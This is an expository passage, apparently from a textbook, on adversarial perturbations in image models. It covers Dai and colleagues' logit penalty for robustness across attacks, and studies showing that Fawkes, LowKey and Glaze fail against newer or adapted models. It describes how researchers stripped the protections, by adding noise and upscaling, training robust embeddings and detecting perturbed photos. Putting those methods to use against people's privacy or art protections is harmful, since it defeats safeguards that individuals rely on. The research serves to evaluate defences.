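Here h(x) is the list of logits for the clean picture, and x′ ranges over the perturbed versions the attack allows. The penalty is large if an attack can move the logits far. Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances each attack can move the logits, plus a term for sampling error. If neither attack can move the logits far, a model that resists one should also do fairly well against the other.

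The table shows accuracy under the first two attacks when each round of fine-tuning used only the newest attack.

| Latest attack used in training | Length-limited attack, no penalty | StAdv, no penalty | Length-limited attack, with penalty | StAdv, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-limited | 69.7% | 2.1% | 69.8% | 48.2% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| Pixel-limited | 70.5% | 11.2% | 69.2% | 47.3% |
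| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 61.6% | 25.8% |

Without the penalty, two further updates removed nearly all the resistance to StAdv that the model had gained. The penalty slowed this loss and also gave the model considerable resistance to StAdv before any training on that attack.

Mixing earlier attacks into each round worked better still. With both the mixing and the penalty, final accuracy under StAdv was 58.5%. But the model was right on only 34.9% of pictures when each picture faced the most damaging of the four attacks. Training a new model on all four attacks from the start reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Dai and colleagues also found that on two other datasets, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning, so the faster method can produce a weaker model.

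### Photographs that have to fool every later model

Some people add perturbations to protect themselves. Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs of a person's face before the person posts them online. A company that collects the photographs typically computes an embedding of each one and identifies a new face by finding the closest embedding. The perturbations move the embeddings of the posted photographs away from those of the person's unaltered face, so a later, unaltered photograph, such as one from a security camera, should match someone else.

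In the attacks discussed so far, the perturbed picture is the test input, which the model has to classify. Here the test input is clean, and the perturbed pictures are in the training data or in the collection that the model searches. Someone who perturbs training data has to publish it before the company chooses its model, whereas someone who perturbs a test input can wait until the model exists and compute a new perturbation for it. An old adversarial example that nobody recomputes is much like a published photograph, because the defender can change the model after the perturbation is fixed.

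*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person had perturbed all of their posted photographs. The table shows how often a model failed to recognise that person in clean photographs, averaged over 20 people.

| Protection | Recognition model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | WebFace | 8% |
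| Fawkes 0.3, Fawkes 1.0 or LowKey | WebFace | 55–77% |
| Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M, the surrogate for Fawkes 1.0 | 100% |
| Fawkes 0.3 on half of the photographs, Fawkes 1.0 on the rest | Celeb1M | 6% |
| LowKey | CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | 16% |

Upgrading Fawkes doesn't change photographs already online. Version 0.3 worked only on its own surrogate, WebFace. Anyone who had used it on half of their photographs gained nothing by switching to version 1.0, because the model could still match new pictures to the older ones. Even a single unperturbed photograph greatly reduced the protection.

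The perturbation tools are public, so a company can use them itself instead of waiting for a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues perturbed photographs of other people and trained a model to give the clean and perturbed versions similar embeddings. The model's error rate was then no higher for protected users than for anyone else. They also trained a detector that found perturbed photographs with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard those photographs.

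The face experiments provide only limited evidence about the effect of time. Fawkes 1.0 failed against MagFace, released a month earlier, and LowKey failed against a model based on CLIP, which came out the same month as LowKey. The protections failed because the models were different, whether or not they were newer. An ImageNet experiment in the same paper tests the effect of age more directly. The researchers used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to compute perturbations on four networks available in 2015, then tested them on later networks.

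| Victim | Year | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | 2019 | 79% | 29% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The paper calls the old perturbations nearly ineffective on later models, which is fair if judged by top-five accuracy, since ViT's fell only from 97% to 86%. But ViT's top guess was wrong much more often than on clean pictures. A model's age isn't the only factor, because the 2019 network did worse than one from 2018, and the most resistant network was a transformer, while none of the surrogates were. The experiment measures only errors, so it doesn't show how often an old perturbation would still produce a chosen target class.

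Features of a target class can make perturbed training data more damaging. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) used perturbations aimed at other classes, with a budget of 8/255, and reduced a face classifier's accuracy on protected people to 8%. A model trained on these perturbed photographs can learn to associate one person's hidden features with another person's name, as in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. The protection may still fail after the photographs are published, because a later model may not use the same features.

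### Protecting an artist's style

Artists face a similar problem when someone fine-tunes an image generator on a few of their pictures to produce new ones in the same style. Glaze and Mist perturb the pictures so that the generator's encoder represents them as if they were in a different style, which is a targeted attack whose target is a style. Anti-DreamBooth instead disrupts the part of the generator that removes noise. *Glaze* (2023) reported that the tool made imitation markedly less successful and that artists would accept fairly large perturbations in exchange for protection.

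Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that Glaze's protection weakened considerably when they switched to a different fine-tuning program. The two programs differed mainly in software library, model and training settings, and neither was designed to defeat Glaze.

They then deliberately tried to remove the perturbations, using pictures by ten artists. One successful method added random noise to each picture and passed it through a public tool for enlarging images. The tool had learned to clean up noisy pictures, so it removed much of the perturbation along with the noise. Online workers compared the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected art, and the researchers concluded that people could easily bypass all three protections. The researchers did not use artists as judges, because most of the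 artists they approached were reluctant to take part.

Hönig and colleagues told Glaze's developers about their results, and the developers then released version 2.1, which protects against these specific methods. Artists can use it on new work, but it can't change pictures that someone has already downloaded.
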